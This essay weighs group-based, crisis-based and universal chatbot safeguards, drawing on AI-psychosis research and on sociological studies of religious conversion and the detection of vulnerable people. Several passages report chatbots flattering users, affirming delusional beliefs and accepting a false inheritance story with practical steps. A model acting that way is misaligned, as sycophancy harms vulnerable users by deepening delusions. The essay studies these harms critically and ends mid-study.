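# Should chatbot safeguards look for users in crisis or for diagnosed vulnerable groups?

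## Three ways to decide whom a chatbot should protect

People use chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Replika for company and emotional support as well as for work. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) cites research that ranked therapy and companionship first among the reported uses of AI in 2025. Some users have developed delusions (fixed beliefs that contrary evidence does not shift) over weeks of talking with a chatbot that agreed with them. Others have come to depend on a chatbot, or have told it about suicidal plans and got no useful answer. The companies that make chatbots and the lawmakers who regulate them have to decide who should get extra protection from such harms, and how to recognise those people.

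Suppose a forty-year-old man has never seen a psychiatrist and has no diagnosis. He lost his job in March, his partner moved out in April, and since then he has talked to a chatbot every night until two or three in the morning. Whether he gets any extra protection depends on whether the safeguard's designers look for a diagnosis or for recent circumstances like his.

Group-based protection applies to a person because of a lasting attribute, such as age or a psychiatric diagnosis. It does nothing for this man. Crisis-based protection applies to anyone while they show signs of acute distress or major life disruption, and lapses afterwards. The chatbot might suggest that he stop for the night, or put him in touch with a person if he mentions suicide, and it would go back to normal once he was sleeping and working again. Universal protection is built into how the chatbot behaves towards every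 user. If the company has trained its chatbot not to flatter people or go along with false beliefs, he benefits without anyone finding out about the job.

Suppose a woman with schizophrenia has been well on medication for eight years and uses the same chatbot for recipes and work emails. Group-based protection covers her permanently, but only if she discloses her diagnosis or the company infers it from what she writes. She may then get shorter sessions or more guarded answers regardless of what she is typing. Crisis-based protection applies only if she shows signs of a relapse. Universal protection gives her the same safeguards as everyone else.

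Actual proposals tend to mix these approaches. Olisaeloka and colleagues want laboratories to audit their models before release for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with and flatter the user, which is a universal measure. They also want crisis-based measures, including break prompts and "sleep nudges" for people whose use becomes very intense, and quick routes to human support when risk signals appear. Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), in *Characterizing the spiral*, mention digital advance statements. In psychiatry, patients write an advance statement while well to say what care they want if they fall ill again. A digital version would be a hybrid, because people with a history of illness would write it and it would take effect in a crisis.

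Universal and crisis-based protection can also be hard to tell apart. In *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”*, the psychiatrists Hudon and Stip (2025) recommend training general-purpose models to recognise delusional themes and gently de-escalate them. This protection is universal if the chatbot responds this way whenever such a theme comes up, whoever the user is. It becomes crisis-based when the company flags the user and the chatbot treats that user's later messages differently.

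### What a detector can get wrong

Crisis-based protection needs a way to tell who is in crisis, and terms from medical testing help describe how well a detector works. The base rate is how common a condition is among the people or conversations examined. OpenAI, for instance, has reported possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users active in a given week. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the detector flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. A false positive is a person or conversation that the detector wrongly flags as being in crisis. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are true cases.

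When a very small share of users are in crisis, a detector whose sensitivity and specificity look good can still have poor positive predictive value, because even a small false-positive rate applies to an enormous number of people who are fine. Group-based protection avoids this problem only where the attribute is on record. A company that guesses ages or diagnoses from conversations is also using a detector, which makes the same kinds of errors. Much of the appeal of universal protection is that it doesn't require classifying users at all.

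### Labels and layers

The dispute over group labels is older than chatbots and comes largely from research ethics. *Why bioethics needs a concept of vulnerability* (Rogers, Mackenzie and Dodds, 2012) traces the labelling to the Belmont Report, a 1979 American document on protecting research subjects, which singled out racial minorities, poor people, the very sick and people in institutions for special attention. Ethics committees that followed this approach could exclude children, pregnant women and people with mental illnesses from research, which left doctors knowing less about how to treat them. The list of vulnerable groups also grew to include nearly everyone. Definitions of vulnerability in financial regulation and in European and Californian law still differ on whether they name groups or circumstances.

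Florencia Luna, an Argentine bioethicist, instead describes vulnerability as layers that circumstances can add or remove. In a 2021 interview for the podcast Just Emergencies, *Vulnerability as Layers*, she says that a woman is not vulnerable simply by being a woman, but acquires a layer of vulnerability if she lives in a country where she cannot end an unwanted pregnancy, as was the case in Argentina when Luna gave the interview. Luna treats each layer as a disposition that does harm only when triggered. Hospital staff in the Covid-19 pandemic were educated people with few other layers, but a lack of protective equipment was a trigger, and the right response was to get them equipment. Some layers also cascade, which means they bring on others. On this account, a policymaker should rank layers by how harmful and how probable they are, then remove or weaken the worst and prevent their triggers.

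In these terms, the woman with schizophrenia has a serious layer but currently no trigger. The man's layers are recent, and his triggers are already present: he is short of sleep and alone at three in the morning. On Luna's account, he should get attention first, but her diagnosis still matters because a disposition persists even when nothing is triggering it. If she also lost her job and partner, she would plausibly be in more danger than he is. The account therefore supports considering diagnoses along with other layers and triggers.

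Rogers and colleagues divide vulnerability by its source. Inherent vulnerability comes from having a body, having needs and depending on other people, and its extent varies with age, health and disability. Situational vulnerability comes from a person's circumstances and may be brief, intermittent or lasting. In their example, a family whose home has flooded is vulnerable for some weeks if it has insurance, savings and government help, but may remain vulnerable more or less permanently in a poor country with no such support. They also distinguish dispositional vulnerability, which is only potential, from "occurrent" vulnerability, where the need is present now.

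Group-based protection roughly corresponds to inherent vulnerability, and crisis-based protection to situational vulnerability. As the flood shows, a safeguard that lapses can suit one person and fail another after the same event. For example, a rule that ended extra care thirty days after a job loss would suit someone with savings and friends but fail someone with neither.

The third source in the scheme, pathogenic vulnerability, arises from abusive relationships, unjust institutions and protective measures that backfire. Rogers and colleagues give the example of the Australian government's Northern Territory Emergency Response of 2007, which was ostensibly meant to protect Aboriginal communities but, they argue, created new vulnerabilities. A chatbot safeguard could backfire on a smaller scale. Nielsen and Osler (2026), in *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, worry that people who fear being called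 psychotic will hide their chatbot use from the relatives, friends and clinicians best placed to notice trouble. Similarly, users who learn that certain sentences trigger a warning may stop typing them. A crisis flag carries this risk as much as a diagnosis does, even though the flag is temporary.

Luna admires this work but rejects the taxonomy because layers shift too much for fixed categories. For the design of safeguards, this disagreement matters less than the two sides' shared objection to labelling whole groups. *Shared decision making in mental health*, an article that applies Luna's idea to psychiatry, points out that people labelled "mentally ill", like the woman above, may have quite different vulnerabilities, or none. Rogers and colleagues are almost as critical of the opposite view, that everyone is vulnerable, because it weakens the response to particular needs. This is a reason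 not to rely on universal protection alone, since a chatbot that is moderately careful with everybody may still not be careful enough with the man at three in the morning.

These conceptual arguments explain why a diagnosis is a crude guide to how much danger one person is in, but they cannot establish whether a diagnosis or a recent loss is the better guide among chatbot users.

### Osler's doubt and the clinical view

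Lucy Osler, a philosopher at the University of Exeter who co-wrote *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, says in the Nautilus interview *Why You're More Likely to Develop AI-Psychosis than to Join a Cult* (2026) that we should not "posit a small vulnerable group" and assume that everyone else will be fine. The reasoning is that a chatbot can check the capital of France, but not whether a user really has a presentation tomorrow or was the injured party in a break-up. It therefore has to take much of what people say about their own lives at face value, and it tends to elaborate on it and approve.

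*Hallucinating with AI* (Osler, 2025) describes a user who asks Claude how to recover a huge inheritance that a mother is hiding in a Swiss vault; the chatbot accepts the story and offers practical steps. The paper also argues that chatbots especially appeal to people with psychosis and to lonely people. People with psychosis, a loss of contact with reality that often involves delusions or hallucinations, may feel that they no longer share a world with others, while lonely people know there is a shared world but feel shut out of it. Both can find relief in a partner that always goes along with them. One of Osler's cases is Eugene Torres, who had no history of mental illness but came to believe he was trapped in an illusion after talking with ChatGPT about the idea that we live in a computer simulation.

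It is plausible that anyone can fall for flattery, which is a good reason to protect all users. But it does not follow that everyone runs a similar risk of psychosis, and Osler does not claim that it does. In Osler's own example, a chatbot confirms that a person is kind and empathic, which does them little harm. Osler acknowledges in the same interview that, in a strictly clinical sense, concern is greatest for people who already have delusions or certain predispositions.

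That concession is close to the view many clinicians take. Hudon and Stip explain it with the 1977 stress-vulnerability model, in which psychotic disorders emerge when an underlying vulnerability meets stress beyond what the person can adapt to. They consider nightly, emotionally charged chatbot use a new source of stress, especially if it reduces the user's sleep and replaces people who might have disagreed. The risk factors they take from earlier psychosis research include genetic predisposition, childhood trauma, cannabis use, disturbed sleep, isolation and a habit of jumping to conclusions. Augustin and colleagues add a tendency to read too much intention into others, which a chatbot that sounds like a person could easily reinforce.

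Nielsen and Osler support this view by pointing to how many people use chatbots. If chatbots could bring on psychosis in people with no prior vulnerability, they argue, we might expect far more clinical cases than we see. They suggest that chatbots more probably aggravate existing problems, and that people with those problems may seek out more intense conversations to begin with. They consider the term "AI-induced psychosis" about as helpful as "job loss psychosis". Their argument is persuasive against a strong effect on ordinary users, but weaker against a small effect or one limited to people going through a bad few months, since nobody has a good count of cases to compare with the expected number.

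The clinical view also gives less support to group-based protection than it first seems to. Genes and childhood trauma are lasting attributes, but disturbed sleep and isolation, which both affect the man in the example, are not. The stress-vulnerability model has much the same structure as Luna's dispositions and triggers. The remaining dispute is about how much of the harm falls on people whom a list of diagnoses would have identified in advance. Augustin and colleagues distinguish between the chatbot as "amplifier", which worsens existing symptoms, and as "catalyst", where new symptoms appear in someone previously healthy. If nearly all serious cases involve amplification of an illness already on record, the case for group-based protection is strong, but a safeguard tied to diagnosis would miss every catalyst case.

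There is little evidence on the proportions. In a study of health records from one large American medical setting, *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, chatbot use that worsened psychosis was most common among patients in their first episode. This fits the clinical view, but it is a problem for a safeguard that relies on diagnosis, because someone at the start of a first episode will often not have one. The study's prevalence estimate covers only patients diagnosed with psychosis, so it cannot show how often chatbots harm people who never become ill enough to receive that diagnosis. A safeguard might use age instead of diagnosis. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* notes that the early stage of many schizophrenia-spectrum disorders falls in adolescence and early adulthood, the ages at which people also use these systems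 most. Protection that ends at eighteen would cover only part of that period. Most of the rest of the literature is still theoretical. Six of the seven articles on AI psychosis in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* were conceptual.

### The claim from research on religious recruitment

With so little direct evidence, the case for crisis-based protection rests partly on an empirical claim from the sociology of religion that disruption in people's lives and weak outside ties predict who will join a new religious group better than personality does. Outside ties are close relationships with people who do not belong to the group or, for chatbot users, with other people. The claim draws heavily on a model of conversion that the sociologists John Lofland and Rodney Stark published in 1965. Other researchers dispute the claim, partly because many people lose a job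 or a partner and never join such a group.

Even if the claim is right, it does not transfer directly to chatbots. Personality is different from age or diagnosis, so even if personality predicts little, a psychiatric history might still predict harm. Chatbots also differ from sects. Osler points out that delusions shared between people usually take a lot of effort or bad luck to develop, and that the other people involved have their own contact with the world, whereas a chatbot is always available and the conversation always centres on the user. Friends and family might therefore matter even more for chatbot users than for converts, because they would be the only source of disagreement. Chatbots might also draw in people with plenty of friends, whom a sect's recruiters could not have reached.

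## Two studies of religious recruits, 1965 and 1980

The model behind this claim comes from fieldwork on one very small group, described in *Becoming a World-Saver* (Lofland and Stark, 1965). In 1959 a former professor from Seoul, whom the paper calls Miss Lee, arrived in a university town in the Pacific Northwest. She taught the message of a Korean prophet who expected God to restore the world to the state of the Garden of Eden by 1967. Within two years she had five fully committed followers. Local clergymen objected, two women converts left their husbands and children, and in December 1960 the group moved to a large city on the West Coast. By mid-1963 there were 21 converts. Lofland and Stark disguised the names, but later sociologists identify the group as the start of the Unification Church in America, whose members the press called Moonies.

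Lofland and Stark, then graduate students, observed the group from early 1962 to mid-1963 and less intensively for another year. They interviewed converts, their families and workmates, and some people who had shown interest but not joined. For 15 of the 21 converts, they collected information on every condition in their model. The converts were mostly white, Protestant and under 35. They typically lived in shared houses, paid their wages from menial jobs into a common fund, and spent their spare time looking for recruits.

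### Seven conditions for conversion

By conversion Lofland and Stark mean giving up one ordered view of the world for another. They wanted to know why anyone would do this for an obscure group that most people looked down on. Their model works like a funnel, in which each condition leaves fewer people who might join. To convert, a person must:

1. feel an acute and lasting tension between the life they want and the life they have;
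2. have a religious outlook, so that they look to an unseen realm for the causes and cures of their problems, and not to psychiatry or politics;
3. have become a religious seeker, someone who finds ordinary churches inadequate and is looking for something better;
4. meet the group at a turning point, when old commitments have ended or failed, or are about to, and they must do something different;
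5. form a bond of affection with at least one member, or have one already;
6. have no outside ties strong enough to hold them back;
7. spend time with members every day, or even every hour.

Tension, a religious outlook and seeking are "predisposing" conditions, which describe the person before any contact with the group. The other four are "situational". Lofland and Stark class the turning point as situational because it has to come shortly before the person meets the group or at about the same time. Someone who meets every condition except daily contact becomes what they call a verbal convert, a sincere believer who takes no active part. Daily contact turns verbal converts into "total" ones. One woman resisted for about 11 months before giving up her private apartment and moving in with the group. Within two months she had gone from lukewarm belief to complete dedication, and she later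 returned to Germany as a missionary.

The life histories make the model easier to judge. Merwin, who converted at 29, wanted to be rich. He had served in the Marines, dropped in and out of university, and lived as a recluse in a run-down cottage while he worked at a plywood plant and read left-wing and occult literature. After marrying his neighbour Alice, he bought and furnished a large house to let to students. His turning point came when the city condemned the building and he went bankrupt. The bond came through Alice, a friend of the first American to take up Miss Lee's teaching. For months Merwin and Alice believed without doing much about it, and they became fully committed only after Miss Lee moved into their home.

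Lester, who was 25, had a milder turning point: he had lost interest in his graduate studies. He had earlier entered a Lutheran seminary after a series of hallucinations, left within a year, and won a fellowship for graduate work in linguistics. He believed he was destined to revive the church single-handed, and he was troubled about his relationship with another man. Many people in local religious circles knew him, but none was a close friend, and he got on badly with his parents and stepparents. He became strongly attached to Miss Lee and turned his life over to her some weeks before he had settled his intellectual doubts. Lofland and Stark described conversion as "coming to accept the opinions of one's friends".

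They also describe a few people who nearly joined. One former soldier moved back and forth between the group's headquarters and the psychiatric ward of a veterans' hospital, unable to decide whether his problems were religious or psychiatric. A newly married student grew close to Lester and Miss Lee and began to accept the teaching, but the meetings embarrassed his wife. One night he rushed in before a prayer meeting and said in tears that he was finished with the group, although he still thought its message was probably true. It took him months to stop believing it. His case is the study's best evidence that an outside tie can protect someone, because his marriage kept him out of the group while he still believed its message.

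Most turning points came from a recent move, the loss of a job, or finishing, failing or leaving school. Illness and the end of a marriage were less common. Some of the events were ordinary. Minnie Mae, a housewife, was at a turning point because she no longer had a pre-school child at home. Another convert was seventeen and had just graduated from high school, and two were college students in their last semester with vague plans. A turning point in this sense is much broader than a crisis. A safeguard that looked for acute distress or major disruption would probably have flagged Merwin because of his bankruptcy but missed Minnie Mae and the high school graduate.

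### What fifteen matching cases can establish

Only the turning point and weak outside ties directly support a safeguard based on people's recent circumstances. Lofland and Stark consider the predisposing conditions just as necessary, and these had been present for some time before the converts met the group. In Luna's terms, the predisposing conditions are layers and the turning point is a trigger. In Lofland and Stark's model, losing a job does not lead to conversion unless the person is already frustrated, religiously inclined and searching.

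Lofland and Stark end by playing down personality. They hope to dispel the assumption that some "deep" connection ties people to the world views they adopt, and they suggest that this group's main advantage over other unusual religious groups was that it was there. Their argument is about which group a person joins, and it leaves open whether people who join any such group differ from those who join none.

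The study also doesn't show that psychiatric history is irrelevant. Miss Lee, Lester and a convert named Bertha all had hallucinations before they joined, and most of the ministers Bertha told about hers advised psychiatric help. Lofland and Stark point out that such experiences were far from universal among the converts, and they report none for Merwin. A screen for psychiatric symptoms would therefore have found some of these people and missed others, which is also roughly what someone who holds the clinical view of chatbot harm would expect.

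Lofland and Stark built their model from the same converts who then fitted it, which makes it less impressive that "all the available data conform to the model". Some of the conditions are also defined very broadly. Merwin thought of himself as an agnostic, but he counts as a religious seeker because he was interested in the occult. With definitions this broad, a random group of young adults with some interest in religion could easily produce 15 matches out of 15.

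A comparison group would have helped settle the matter, but Lofland and Stark had only stories about people who drifted away, not the same information they collected about converts. They concede that a sizeable part of the population probably had the same kinds of problems as the converts. They suggest that converts felt their problems more acutely and for longer, but they did not measure tension in converts or anyone else. Stark later acknowledged the gap in *Doing Field Studies of Religious Movements*, written with Pitchford and Bader, which explains that he and Lofland had relied on narrative field notes and ended up with "far too little information on nonconverts" to test their explanation as thoroughly as they would have liked.

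Lofland and Stark can have observed only some of the converts both before and during conversion, although Stark recalls in *Extracting Social Scientific Models from Mormon History* that they went out to see conversion happen and observed the same people at both stages. Merwin, Alice, Bertha, Minnie Mae and their friend Elmer had all joined in the Northwest before the fieldwork began in 1962, and much of the published argument rests on their cases. For the period before they joined, Lofland and Stark had to depend on what converts, relatives and neighbours remembered.

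It is unclear how widely Lofland meant the model to apply. The 1965 article offers it as a starting point for work on other groups, but cautions that few of its features may generalise. In a book the following year, he suggested that it applied universally. According to Breschel's encyclopedia entry on Lofland, he later maintained that it was only an example of how to develop a model for one particular movement. By then, other researchers had started applying it to many kinds of groups.

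### The test on Nichiren Shoshu

Snow and Phillips (1980), in *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model*, tested the model on Nichiren Shoshu of America, an offshoot of a Japanese Buddhist movement. Its members chanted to a small sacred scroll to obtain material, physical and spiritual benefits. They hoped to change the world by recruiting more and more people, an ambition similar to that of Miss Lee's followers, but unlike her followers they did not live communally. The movement had fewer than 500 American followers in 1960 and claimed more than 200,000 by the time of the study.

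Snow took part in the movement for a year and a half as a nominal convert. He attended meetings about three nights a week, went on recruiting trips, took phone calls from members at all hours and gave a testimony when asked. Not everyone he dealt with knew he was a researcher. He and Phillips also interviewed 15 core members and randomly sampled 504 testimonies, six a month, from the movement's newspaper between 1966 and 1974, except for two years of issues they could not obtain. The newspaper was partly a recruiting aid, so the sample consists mainly of committed members, most of whom said they had improved.

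The testimonies are consistent with the condition of tension, but they are weak evidence for it, because most people could list personal problems. Members recalled about three each from the time before they joined. Sixty-nine per cent mentioned spiritual problems, such as a lack of purpose, and 43% mentioned material ones, such as unemployment or debt. Snow and Phillips compare these figures with a 1957 survey of American adults, in which roughly 41% reported marital problems, 75% had had trouble raising their children, and 19% had at some time felt close to a nervous breakdown. The comparison is rough, since the survey covered different people and different questions, and was done between nine and seventeen years before the testimonies appeared.

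The religious conditions had less support. Only 22% of the members with usable testimonies had looked to religion or the supernatural for answers before joining, or had thought of themselves as seekers, while 35% had tried to deal with their difficulties through things like drugs, alcohol, diet or exercise. By then, Lofland himself had noticed that a number of people with no religious background were joining groups like the Unification Church.

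For turning points, Snow and Phillips could use 330 of the 504 testimonies, because the rest lacked information on the member's outlook, turning point or route into the movement. The most common events were:

| Event reported from before joining | Members | Share of 330 |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment or loss of a job | 52 | 16% |
| Divorce or separation | 46 | 14% |
| Military service or the draft | 38 | 12% |
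| Dropping out of school | 36 | 11% |
| Time in an institution | 34 | 10% |
| Attempting or contemplating suicide | 17 | 5% |
| Close encounter with death | 15 | 4% |
| None mentioned | 92 | 28% |

So 72% reported something that could count as a turning point. Snow and Phillips add that 21% had described themselves as hippies, drifters or the like, which would bring the total to roughly 93%. That total is right only if none of these people had also lost a job, divorced or left school, which is hard to believe. The 72% is also uncertain because of the missing testimonies. If none of the 174 excluded members had been at a turning point, the share would fall to 47%.

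Even if the 72% figure is reliable, it does not show that turning points make people more likely to convert. That would require knowing how many Americans of the same age went through one of these events in the same years. Many young men faced the draft in the late 1960s, and very few of them took up chanting. The testimonies also give no fixed period for the event, so a divorce years earlier might count as much as one from the previous month. Snow and Phillips accept that a turning point may make conversion easier, but the 28% who mentioned none count against Lofland and Stark's stronger claim that one is necessary.

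### How converts retell their past

Snow and Phillips's more basic objection is that converts look back on their lives through the beliefs they have just adopted. One man recalled that before he joined "I thought I was pretty cool"; after chanting for a while, he decided he had been a total loser. Others said they had not been aware of any serious problems until the movement taught them to see them. In such cases the tension seems to come from the conversion. In *The Convert as a Social Type*, Snow and Machalek (1983) call this biographical reconstruction and treat it as one of the signs of a convert. Their examples include a couple who had thought they were happily married and now believed illusions had hidden them from each other.

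Turning points present the same difficulty. Members of Nichiren Shoshu often mentioned a divorce or a lost job, but they seldom called it a turning point. They used the term for moments after joining when they came to feel at one with the movement. One nurse had been chanting for some time while things went badly at work and with her teenage son. She said her turning point was a convention in San Diego. A young shop worker described the moment at a similar gathering when the movement's leader waved to her and gave her a "V" sign. Snow and Phillips conclude that the turning point may be an "artifact of the conversion process" rather than one of its causes.

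McKinnon, in *The sociology of conversion narratives*, takes this further, drawing on Aristotle and the philosopher Paul Ricoeur. Any story needs something to go wrong at the beginning, and many stories have a moment when the characters see where events have been leading. A convert who explains how they came to join will therefore supply a trouble and a turning point. The same person could tell a prospective employer or a divorce court a different story about the same life, leaving out most of the events in the conversion story. McKinnon suspects that Lofland and Stark may have mistaken the structure of a story for stages in a process.

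This is a serious objection to the evidence on tension. It is less damaging to the evidence on turning points, which include events such as a bankruptcy as well as the feeling that one's life is about to change. A convert may exaggerate what a bankruptcy meant, but the court will have a record of it. Greil and Rudy (1984) make this distinction in *What Have We Learned From Process Models Of Conversion?* They would trust a convert's statement that they met the group shortly after moving to San Francisco more than the statement that this was a time of great tension. Pitchford and colleagues likewise think it fairly easy to ask members whom they knew in a group before joining, even though their accounts of why they joined tend to follow the group's doctrine.

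Crisis-based protection depends mainly on such events and on distress visible at the time, so much of the criticism does not undermine it. But memory also affects which events people choose to mention. Someone who believes that chanting rescued them has a reason to mention a lost job, while someone whose testimony is about a bad temper may leave it out. The true share of members who had been through a disruption could be higher or lower than 72%. People who describe how a chatbot drew them into a delusional spiral are also looking back, and they may begin the story with a break-up they would otherwise have forgotten.

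### Outside ties that helped recruitment

Snow and Phillips's other main objection is to the view that converts must be isolated or must have loosened their outside ties. As evidence, they report that 270 of the 330 members (82%) had come in through people they already knew, 58% through friends and 24% through relatives. Strangers had recruited only two of the 15 most active members of the local group that Snow joined.

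The 82% does not quite show that, because a friendship with someone already in the movement is a tie to a member. Lofland and Stark had also found that conversions often ran along existing friendships. Merwin came in through his wife, and Elmer through Merwin. A count of who introduced whom cannot answer the question about outside ties, which is whether the recruit also had close relationships with people who did not belong, and whether those people tried to stop the recruit from joining.

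Members' accounts of the people around them are better evidence. The movement taught that a person's misfortunes result from their own actions, and converts who accepted this stopped blaming parents, flatmates and colleagues. One woman said she had come to see in herself the faults she had criticised in her roommate, and that the two now got on. Leaders also had a practical reason to encourage such friendships, since every outsider was a possible recruit. Snow and Phillips cite a study of a fundamentalist Christian sect in which some parents approved of the group and supported their children's involvement. These cases show that converts can have strong outside ties, although neither study measured how often they did.

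Snow and Phillips offer two reasons why their results differ from the earlier ones. First, communal groups ask for more of a member's time and loyalty, so a person who joins one may have to loosen other ties, whether or not they were already weak. Second, relatives are likely to object when someone joins a group with a bad public reputation, and the convert then has to ignore them, hide what is going on or break with them. One convert to Miss Lee's group, a German immigrant who was close to his mother, waited months after accepting the teaching to tell her, and she disowned him. Nichiren Shoshu had worked hard to appear respectable, and its members could chant at home without upsetting anyone much.

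Stark later reached a similar view by considering how movements grow. Small new movements often attract people who lack close ties, for situational or psychological reasons, but these recruits bring in few friends, so the movements grow slowly. A fast-growing church such as the Mormons has to spread through families and friendships. Its missionaries had dismal results when they knocked on strangers' doors, but did much better when a Mormon friend or relative of the potential recruit arranged and hosted the meeting.

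Chatbot use is more like Nichiren Shoshu than Miss Lee's household, because it is common and respectable and nobody has to leave home for it. A user's friends may well use the same chatbot and see nothing to object to, so having friends does not ensure that somebody will disagree with what it tells the user. That could change once the user's beliefs become strange enough to hide, when the situation is more like that of the German immigrant and his mother. A safeguard that checks only whether a user has people in their life would miss this difference.

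### Ten groups compared

Greil and Rudy tried to find out when the model holds by comparing ten published case studies, including Lofland and Stark's movement and Nichiren Shoshu. The others dealt with Hare Krishna, the Divine Light Mission, the Mormons and a breakaway Mormon group, two Christian communities, an occult church and a UFO group. For each one they judged whether the evidence fitted each of the seven conditions. Their judgements add up as follows:

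| Condition | Present | Mixed | Absent | No evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tension | 7 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Religious outlook | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Seeking | 6 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Turning point | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Bonds with members | 8 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Weak or neutralised outside ties | 6 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Intensive interaction | 9 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

These figures count groups, not people, and Greil and Rudy urge extreme caution in reading them. Each researcher had defined the conditions differently, and Greil and Rudy often had to accept the researcher's verdict without seeing the data. They also doubt that everyone in a group had joined for the same reasons. In one of the Christian communities, only about half the recruits had changed their behaviour drastically. Greil and Rudy put little weight on the rows for tension, religious outlook and turning points. Nichiren Shoshu, for example, is counted as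 a case where the turning point was present, although the researchers who studied it had concluded that the turning point might be a product of conversion. Greil and Rudy also cite Max Heirich's finding that converts to Catholic Pentecostalism did not report significantly more tension than a matched sample of other people.

The pattern for outside ties is clearer, and it agrees with Snow and Phillips. Greil and Rudy class five of the ten groups as stigmatised, and the same five required members to break radically with their previous social roles. Outside ties were weak or neutralised in all five. Among the five more respectable groups, they were weak or neutralised only in the occult church. Its members led ordinary middle-class lives and nobody pressed them to give up their friends, but they seem to have had few close friends to begin with. Seeking divides the groups in the same way, probably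 because people are unlikely to come across a stigmatised and inward-looking group unless they are already looking for something like it.

Greil and Rudy found that only bonds with members and intensive interaction seemed necessary in every kind of group, the same two conditions that Snow and Phillips had picked out. In *Conversion*, an article in the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society, the sociologist James Richardson also traces the model's empirical problems mainly to its predisposing conditions. Lofland had become dissatisfied with the model for another reason. In *Becoming a World-Saver Revisited* (1977), he criticised it as "antiinteractionist" and urged students to study how people go about converting themselves.

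But "indispensable" is too strong a word for the evidence. Bonds with members were missing among the Mormon converts and in the UFO group, whose structure and beliefs discouraged them. Greil and Rudy reply that the Mormons had perhaps only changed churches, and Snow and Phillips say much the same of the UFO group, whose recruits already believed most of what it taught. They may be right, but if cases without bonds are never treated as real conversions, no case could count against the claim. The finding on interaction has a similar weakness. The UFO group did not encourage members to spend much time talking to one another, but Greil and Rudy count it as fitting the finding because it demanded a very high level of commitment. In communal groups, spending all day with other members is also a large part of what being a full convert means, so it can hardly be a separate cause.

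The remaining finding, that people come to share the beliefs of those they like and see constantly, is plausible and fairly consistent. Unlike a lasting attribute or a recent misfortune, the liking and the time spent together develop after the first meeting, and an observer can watch them grow without relying on anyone's memory. If chatbots influence people in a similar way, then for the man who lost his job and his partner, talking to a chatbot every night until three is more of a warning sign than either loss.

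## Studies that compare joiners with people who did not join

To find out whether a lost job or a lack of friends predicts conversion, a researcher has to know how common these are among people who met the same group and did not join. Eileen Barker, a sociologist at the London School of Economics, was unusually well placed to find such people. In the 1970s, many British parents and journalists believed that the Unification Church brainwashed its recruits. Barker (2011) recalls in *Stepping out of the Ivory Tower* that a member asked whether she would study the church if she had access to it. She insisted on independent funding and a full membership list, so that she could choose interviewees at random, and the arrangements took about two years. Most interviews lasted eight hours or more, and she lived in the church's centres for days or weeks at a time.

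### Guests at Unification Church workshops

Throughout 1979, Barker tracked more than a thousand people who had accepted invitations to the church's residential workshops in and around London. Ninety per cent did not join, and most of those who did left of their own accord within two years. By her count, 8% joined for more than a week, and less than 4% were still members in 1981.

Barker was arguing against brainwashing, since a method that fails nine times out of ten is clearly not irresistible. The study is also useful for examining who joins, because the roughly 900 people who went home had heard the same lectures and met the same members as the hundred who joined. Barker also had questionnaires from people at several stages of recruitment. Field's *Demographic profile of members and prospective joiners of the Unification Church* lists 224 British members, 217 people who attended workshops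 and 1,621 who applied to attend one.

In *The Making of a Moonie* (1984), Barker reported that the guests who seemed most suggestible or adrift tended to go home, or to join and soon leave. Those who stayed more often came from secure, conventional families that valued duty and service, and they were looking for something to devote themselves to. This counts against the idea that the Unification Church simply recruited people with psychological problems, nor does it support the idea that it recruited people who had just been through a crisis.

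Even if disruption makes people more likely to join, it might be of little use for identifying which individuals will. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 guests join, that 72% of the joiners had been through a disruption, the share in the Nichiren Shoshu testimonies, and that half of the other guests had too. Then 72 joiners and 450 non-joiners would have had a disruption. About 14% of the guests with a disruption would join, more than double the 6% among the rest, but 86% of the guests flagged for a disruption would be false positives.

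The study may also understate the effect of disruption, because the workshop guests had already accepted an invitation. Barker counted fewer than 150 Unificationists in Britain, so people willing to spend time at a workshop were a very unusual group. If losing a job makes someone more likely to accept an invitation from a stranger in the street, that effect occurs before the workshop begins, and joiners and non-joiners may look much the same. A study that compared only people who already talk to a chatbot for hours every night would have the same problem.

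The American psychiatrist Marc Galanter did a smaller study of the same kind, *Psychological Induction into the Large-Group* (1980), with 104 workshop guests in the United States. Barker describes its results as remarkably similar to hers. Guests filled in questionnaires during the workshops, before they had decided whether to join, so membership could not have influenced their answers. The most useful comparison is between the guests who joined and those who stayed for most of the programme and then left. Both groups liked the members and accepted much of the teaching, but those who left had stronger ties to people outside.

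This is better evidence that outside ties protect people than anything in the two earlier studies of recruits. It fits the case of the newly married student who gave up Miss Lee's group while still half believing its message. But only about ten of Galanter's guests joined, so a few different answers could have changed the result.

### Stress before a conversion

Greil and Rudy cite a finding by the sociologist Max Heirich against the condition of tension. In *Change of Heart* (1977), Heirich compared Catholics who had joined the Pentecostal movement within their church with other Catholics. Many converts recalled trouble beforehand, but so did the others. If Heirich had interviewed only the converts, stress would have looked like a good explanation. The influence of people already in the movement mattered more, though mainly for Catholics who were already looking for something religious.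 Heirich gathered all of this information after the conversions.

The psychologist Chana Ullman got a different result when she interviewed 40 converts to four religions and 30 people who had not converted. The converts remembered unhappier childhoods and more distress. Of the converts, 80% reported serious distress in the two years before converting, including despair, doubts about their own worth and estrangement from other people (Zinnbauer and Pargament, 1998, *Spiritual Conversion*). Many also had difficult relationships with their fathers. Ullman's converts had both a recent crisis and a much older problem, so it's hard to know how much each contributed to their conversion.

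In their own study, Zinnbauer and Pargament measured stressful events separately from the feeling of being stressed. They screened 695 students at a university in the American Midwest and studied 130 Christians with an average age of 19. Forty had experienced what they called a conversion in the last two years, 40 had become more religious without one, and 50 had not changed. The students completed a 49-item inventory of recent experiences and a scale of how stressful their lives had felt. The two groups that had changed answered for the six months before the change, and the third group answered for the six months before the study.

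The three groups did not differ significantly in the events they reported. They did differ in how stressed they remembered feeling:

| Average score | Converts | Became more religious | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived stress, before | 32.0 | 31.3 | 26.8 |
| Low self-esteem, before | 15.3 | 14.8 | 12.7 |
| Low self-esteem, at time of study | 9.7 | 9.6 | 11.8 |

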